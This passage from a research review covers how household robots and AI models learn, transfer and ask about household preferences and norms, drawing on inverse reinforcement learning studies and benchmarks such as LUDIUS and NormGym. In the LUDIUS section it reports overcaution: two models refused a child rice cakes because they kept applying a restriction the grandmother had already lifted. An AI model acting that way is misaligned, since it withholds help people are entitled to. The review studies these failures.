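The researchers then applied these reward functions, without further training, to six new kitchen layouts. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more steps in two, and about the same number in one. In all six layouts, the agent trained on Latino participants' play put a higher value on sharing, relative to cooking, than the agent trained on White participants' play.

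The new layouts are very close to the original. The game, goal, possible actions and list of features are unchanged, and only the positions of the player, onions and counters differ. Because the features and their weights are the same, a change in the agents' ranking would have been surprising. The test also involved only agents, so it doesn't show whether Latino participants would still share more when sharing took longer.

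Oliveira and colleagues also tried a task that didn't involve cooking. One agent has more money than another, and both face unpredictable expenses. At each of 100 steps, the richer agent either keeps its money or donates one unit. The researchers translated the features by hand, so that "other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" became "I have the resource". The agent trained on Latino participants' play donated more often.

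This shows that a learned reward function can produce behaviour in a new task once someone has decided which features correspond, but no people played the donation game, so we can't tell whether that decision was right. Oliveira and colleagues point out this gap and cite an example from East Africa, where Maasai men played an economic game differently when the instructions described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. Similarly, giving away an onion may not mean the same thing to people as giving away money, even if both are resources.

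### Different reward functions that explain the same behaviour

Different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Someone who always loads dirty pots into the dishwasher may want clean pots, or may just want them out of sight. Both explanations fit as long as the dishwasher works well. In a home where the dishwasher leaves pots dirty, a robot that had learned the first preference would wash them by hand, while one that had learned the second would keep loading them.

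*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, under many assumptions about how people act on their rewards, no method is guaranteed to avoid such failures. The same is true if the robot weights future outcomes differently from the person it learned from.

Watching the same person in a second environment can rule out some explanations of their behavior, but only if the second environment differs from the first in a way that affects what the person does. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a mathematical example of this.

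Suppose a passenger always wants the top floor. One lift ignores its buttons and goes to the ground floor three times in four. Another goes there about one time in four, and its buttons barely change that. The passenger has little reason to prefer either button, so they press almost at random in both lifts. An observer could conclude that they want the ground floor, because that would explain their choices nearly as well as the truth does. A robot that relied on this conclusion in a lift with working buttons would take them to the wrong floor.

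These two lifts pass an earlier test of whether environments differ enough, but the test assumes the observer knows the passenger's habits perfectly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace this test with a graded measure of how much environments differ. They prove that a reward function learned in at least two sufficiently different environments will transfer to any other if it explains the person's behaviour accurately enough. With one environment, they can guarantee transfer only to slightly altered versions of it.

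Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show what more data can and can't fix. Leaving out constants and slowly growing terms, their limit on how much worse a robot will do in a new environment than it would with the true reward function has this form:

$$\text{loss}\;\lesssim\;\frac{C}{N}+B$$

$N$ is the number of demonstrations and $C$ depends on how complicated the reward function is. $B$ comes from the parts of the reward function that matter in the new environment but have no effect on behaviour in any of the old ones. More demonstrations in the old environments reduce $C/N$ but do not change $B$.

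Their experiments compare sets of ten small simulated environments. In one kind of set, all ten differ from each other to a similar degree. In another, some environments are much alike and others are unusual. The table shows the worst loss (multiplied by 100) across 1,000 new environments, after 100 demonstrations.

| What the system learned from | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
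| One environment, copying the behaviour | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| One environment, inferring a reward function | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| All ten in rotation, inferring a reward function | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| The most informative of the ten, inferring a reward function | 2.86 | 12.63 |

With only one environment to learn from, inferring a reward function worked worse than copying the behaviour. Here, learned reward functions transferred better only after the system had seen several different environments, although people often recommend them because they should transfer better. When the environments differed unevenly, rotation wasted many demonstrations on ones that were nearly the same.

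Choosing where to watch the expert saved even more demonstrations in a test with 100 mazes. Twenty demonstrations in mazes the system chose worked as well as 100 in mazes taken in rotation. The system often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. The expert could only wander at random in these mazes, which was useful evidence that no reachable square was worth more than another.

These were small artificial worlds, and the theory assumes that the person's reward function is the same in all of them. The theory therefore applies when a robot moves to a new home with its owner, but not when the robot gets a new owner.

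### When all the earlier contexts are alike

In the example of the four homes, the knife preference had a small spread, so it looked portable. That spread is evidence about the fifth home only if all five homes come from the same distribution, as partial pooling assumes. If every earlier home had a toddler, the small spread shows that families with toddlers agree about knives, and the family with the teenager may be quite different.

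A random sample of homes would only partly solve this. Suppose one family in five wants its knives left out. The chance that the four homes include no such family is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, and it takes 14 homes to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Real samples are probably worse, since families who buy a household robot in the same city are likely to be similar in income, age and much else. Similarly, a chatbot's users can seem to agree when all the responses they choose between are alike.

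A better model would include the likely reason for a difference. Let $x_j$ be 1 for a home with a small child and 0 for one without, and let the average weight depend on it:

$$w_j \sim N(\mu_0+\mu_1 x_j,\;\tau^2)$$

This can work if the robot has seen both kinds of home. But if all four had toddlers, the robot can learn only that $\mu_0+\mu_1$ is about 2. The weight in the fifth home depends on $\mu_0$ alone, which could be 2, 0 or −1. Unless the robot asks the new family, its best option is to treat this weight as unknown, however consistent the earlier homes were. It would learn more about $\mu_0$ from one earlier home without small children than from a hundred more homes with them.

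## Learning local rules on arrival and deciding when to ask

A robot that has worked only for families with toddlers can't work out in advance how a family with a teenager wants knives handled, but it can learn this after it arrives. The family can tell it the rule, answer its question, or stop it partway through a mistake. By 2020, researchers had built simple systems that learn in each of these ways.

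### Two early robots

*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes a Baxter robot that was taught which objects it could pick up or throw away. When it was about to throw away a red object, its user said, "No Baxter, that's mine!" The robot inferred that it must not throw this object away, that the object belonged to that user, and that it must not throw away that user's things. It then left the other red objects alone because it predicted that they had the same owner.

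Objections can be ambiguous. If someone stops the robot from discarding a cup it believes is unowned, either the cup has an owner or the household has a rule the robot doesn't know. The robot assumed that the object had an owner unless more than 10 per cent of the instructions it had received conflicted with its rules, in which case it looked for a new rule.

In simulations with 20 blocks and three rules, the system was given the owner of each block and learned what it was allowed to do with some or all of them. Its rules were right 99.5 per cent of the time after it had learned about every block and 78.7 per cent after a quarter of them. Assuming that everything is allowed was right 58.3 per cent of the time. When the system had to throw away every block it was allowed to, learning from corrections as it went, it made about six mistakes in 20, compared with 15 if it had learned nothing,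 but six would still be too many if the objects were family photographs instead of blocks.

Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, had a Pepper robot learn local rules by asking questions. They drove it through ten places on a university campus, two of each type: bathroom, classroom, library, office and kitchen. At each place, the robot guessed the type of room from video, checked its guess with the experimenter, and asked up to three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it could talk quietly there. It stored one set of rules for each type of room, so it could apply an answer from one library to another.

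The experimenter told the robot, Pepper, that it couldn't talk quietly in the first library but could in the second. Pepper's estimate changed from a definite no (0) to an interval from 0 to 0.5. The interval records the conflict but doesn't show whether the libraries had different rules or one of the answers was wrong. Ayub and Wagner assume that people answer correctly. Because Pepper chose its questions at random, it never found out whether it could walk around a library. It also filmed a bathroom to work out what kind of room it was, and only then learned that it shouldn't film there.

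### Following stated rules

Current models can take in a list of house rules at once. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests how well they act on such rules in simulated homes. A vision-language model controls a household robot in six settings, each lasting one simulated week, with 750 scored episodes in total. The model receives panoramic images and the residents' words, and it can speak, move, and pick up or hand over objects. Where possible, a program scores each episode from what the robot did and where objects ended up. A language model judges the robot's replies when their meaning matters.

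One setting uses 100 episodes to test norms specific to a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year. The robot receives the house rules in advance. Six recent frontier models passed between 77 and 87 per cent of these episodes, with Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 scoring highest. The much older GPT-4o passed 37 per cent.

Some failures came from following a rule after it no longer applied. In one episode, Emma wants something filling before an exam. The house rules forbid seaweed soup before exams, and her grandmother has said that everyone may now share the food from the ceremony table, including the rice cakes. Kim and colleagues describe eight models' attempts. All eight steered Emma away from the soup, but two also refused her the rice cakes because they were still applying the restriction her grandmother had lifted.

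High scores could also reflect knowledge of Korean customs. To check this, the researchers reversed the rules in 11 episodes, so that the robot had to, for example, serve children before elders or hand something to an elder with one hand instead of two. They ran seven models. Of the 57 combinations of model and episode that had passed under the original rules, 56 also passed under the reversed rules. In the remaining one, Gemini 4 Argon used up its allowance of model calls by repeatedly searching its memory.

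This is strong evidence that the models followed the rules they were given, even when those rules went against custom. They did better with these concrete rules than the smaller models in *RobotValues* did when told to put an abstract value first. However, the rules stated that this family serves children first, so the robot never had to notice it, and a model that couldn't detect any unstated norms could still have passed all 57.

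Choosing only combinations that had already passed also left out episodes that were difficult for a model under the original rules, and GPT-4o contributed just one combination. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that changing one family's stated rules doesn't show that models would do well in other households or cultures. Testing more families would address that limit, but it wouldn't show whether models recognise unstated rules if the robot still received each family's rules in advance.

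### Working out unstated rules

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a newcomer has no list of rules. The newcomer enters a simulated café or shop where the other characters follow an arbitrary rule, such as leaving by a particular door or queueing in a zigzag. Anyone who breaks the rule gets a red X that everybody can see. After 200 steps of watching and acting, the newcomer has to run errands in new scenes where the shortest route always breaks the rule.

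The best language model completed its errands without a violation 55.3 per cent of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the LUDIUS scores because the tasks are too different. Models sometimes changed their behaviour after their own penalties but learned little from other characters' behaviour or penalties. A household robot with this weakness might see a child told off for wearing shoes indoors and still bring muddy shoes inside.

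Models that learn by watching others can also pick up habits that aren't rules. In Wynn, Satija and colleagues' *Reading the Room* (2026), a newcomer had to follow a hidden writing rule, such as replacing "because" with "brimble", before other models would share their answers with it. When the others had personal quirks that nobody enforced, the newcomer copied those along with the rule, even when the researchers penalised this. Similarly, a robot might mistake a grandfather's habit of lining up the remote controls for a rule of the house.

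Both studies used invented rules so that models couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Models may therefore do better in real homes, where many rules are familiar, but prior knowledge helps least with the most local rules.

### An illustration: carry over, ask or wait

If a robot can't reliably work out a rule by watching, it has to decide whether to ask. Suppose a preference from earlier homes still holds in the new one with probability $p$, which partial pooling could estimate. Let $L$ be the cost of acting on the preference when it doesn't hold, $q$ the cost of asking a question, and $B$ the value of the help the family misses if the robot waits when the preference does hold. If people answer correctly, the expected costs are:

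$$\text{carry over}=(1-p)L,\qquad \text{ask}=q,\qquad \text{wait}=pB$$

Carrying the preference over is better than asking when $p$ is above $1-q/L$, and waiting is better than asking when $p$ is below $q/B$. If $q$ is above $LB/(L+B)$, the robot should never ask. It should instead carry the preference over when $p$ is above $L/(L+B)$ and otherwise wait.

The table applies this to two preferences that each have a probability of $p=0.95$ of holding. One is to keep cups in the cupboard above the sink. The other is to tell the owner's daughter when the owner has missed his heart tablets. The costs are invented and show only how the decision works.

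| Preference | $L$ | $B$ | $q$ | Carry over | Ask | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where cups go | 2 | 1 | 1 | **0.10** | 1 | 0.95 |
| Telling the daughter | 1,000 | 20 | 1 | 50 | **1** | 19 |

The robot should put the cups above the sink without asking, but it should ask the owner before telling his daughter anything. If he is asleep when she calls, it should wait, because staying silent has less expected harm than telling her. It should ask him in private, since asking in front of his daughter would reveal the matter to her.

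With these numbers, the robot could skip the question about the tablets only if $p$ were above 0.999. Experience in other homes will almost never justify that much confidence. If the robot starts with no evidence either way and $n$ earlier homes all agree, a standard estimate of the chance that the next one will agree too is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. It would take 998 homes that all agree to reach 0.999, and the new home would still have to resemble them.

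A robot can also learn from a minor mistake instead of asking. If it puts the cups in the wrong place, someone will probably move them. But some people tolerate small annoyances without correcting them. Thirty evenings of uncorrected mistakes would raise the expected loss from carrying over the cup preference from 0.1 to 3, so a single question at the start would have been better. The robot could also look in the cupboard first, which takes almost no effort. Learning from mistakes is not a substitute for asking before disclosing a health matter, because nobody can undo the disclosure.

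LUDIUS makes a similar distinction in its scoring. When an instruction is ambiguous, the robot may make one low-risk, reversible attempt, but it has to ask before throwing something away or touching anything private.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) makes a similar calculation for robots diagnosing their own failures, allowing for unhelpful and wrong answers. In its calculation, a wrong repair carries the same penalty as ten retries. If the penalty for asking a question equals three retries, the robot should ask when its diagnosis has less than a 59 per cent chance of being right. At six retries, the threshold falls to 24 per cent, and at ten the robot should never ask.

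None of the six small open models that Pathak and Krishna tested adjusted properly to the price of asking. Three asked every time, and one seldom asked even when the price was low. The models' stated confidence also didn't indicate whether they were right. Pathak and Krishna therefore recommend basing the decision to ask on measured accuracy and explicit costs. This advice is sensible but harder to follow for household norms, because a developer would first have to measure how often the robot guesses a new family's rules correctly.

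*Whose Is This?* (Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to limit questions. A robot lists an object's plausible owners based on people's roles and past use of the object, and asks only if the list is too long. In a simulated home, it identified the exact owner or owners 98.8 per cent of the time. However, ownership usually has a definite answer, whereas family members may disagree about what a robot should do with their things.

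### The burden of answering

How much a question burdens someone depends partly on when the robot asks it. Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoAsk*, studied this with smart glasses that show a household robot what the wearer sees. The system picks out an object the person is handling and lists tasks the robot might later do with it. It then works out what the robot would need to know for those tasks and drops anything it has already learned. It gives each remaining gap a score from 0 to 2 for relevance to the current activity and another for usefulness, multiplies the two, and asks about the gap with the highest result. While someone drinks from a cup, for example, it might ask what they usually drink from it.

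Eighteen people tidied five objects in each of three rounds in a mock home. In one round they decided for themselves what to teach the robot, in another the robot asked questions after they tidied, and in a third it asked while they tidied. The table shows their average ratings from 1 to 7, where higher is worse.

| Burden | Person decides | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
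| Keeping track of what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall how they handled an object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |

Questions saved people from having to decide what to teach, and asking during the task made it somewhat easier for them to remember. The evidence for increased interruption is only suggestive, because the overall difference between the three conditions was not statistically significant. Eleven of the 18 participants preferred questions during the task, and five preferred them afterwards. One participant wanted to be asked immediately about things whose place varies, but not about things that always go in the same place.

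This was a single session with people aged 19 to 33, and Hu and colleagues did not measure whether the robot learned the right facts. People may also tire of questions after a month. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) proposes a simple precaution in which the robot applies the highest penalty to interruptions just after it has asked something, then gradually lowers that penalty.

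### Residents who disagree

Asking is less useful when the answer depends on whom the robot asks. The Baxter robot refused when a second person told it to throw away an object that it treated as the first person's. When the second person claimed sole ownership, the robot threw the object away, so anyone willing to lie could have overruled the owner. Newer models also do worse when people's interests compete. In LUDIUS, every frontier model had its lowest score in the setting focused on situations involving several people, where the six recent models passed 62 to 77 per cent of episodes.

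Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, propose weighing people's reasons explicitly. Each reason gets a starting score between 0 and 1, then strengthens the options it supports and weakens those it opposes. Their example is a robot choosing between the wishes of a caregiver and a care recipient.

This makes the decision easy to inspect, but the result depends on the starting scores. Suppose neither option starts with an advantage. If the father's wish for privacy starts at 0.9 and his daughter's worry at 0.6, the robot doesn't tell her about the tablets. Swapping the scores makes it tell her. Before weighing anything, the robot needs to identify whose decision it is, and a competent adult normally decides who can have his medical information.

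### Rules people follow but can't state

People also leave out things that seem too obvious to mention. One EgoAsk participant described objects' uses and usual places as things "I basically wouldn't say on my own," and mentioned them only because the system asked.

People may also be wrong about their own reasons, as their answers about vulgarity in the survey of everyday norms suggested. Concrete choices may work better than general questions. A robot could show a family two ways of laying the table instead of asking for their rules about tables. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) describes robots that choose questions by how much they expect to learn, taking into account whether the person can answer.

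A robot can fail to interpret even a good answer. When Pathak and Krishna replaced answers that named a listed cause with more natural remarks, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers," accuracy fell from nearly 80 per cent to about 50 per cent for two of the four models tested.

A robot can fill some of the gaps by watching people. The robot in *COOL* (2026) worked out who owned things in an office from long-term observation, without asking anyone. This works for rules that show up in what people do, but many rules are about what people avoid. If a family never mentions an illness in front of guests, the robot may see no sign of the rule until someone, possibly the robot itself, brings up the illness.
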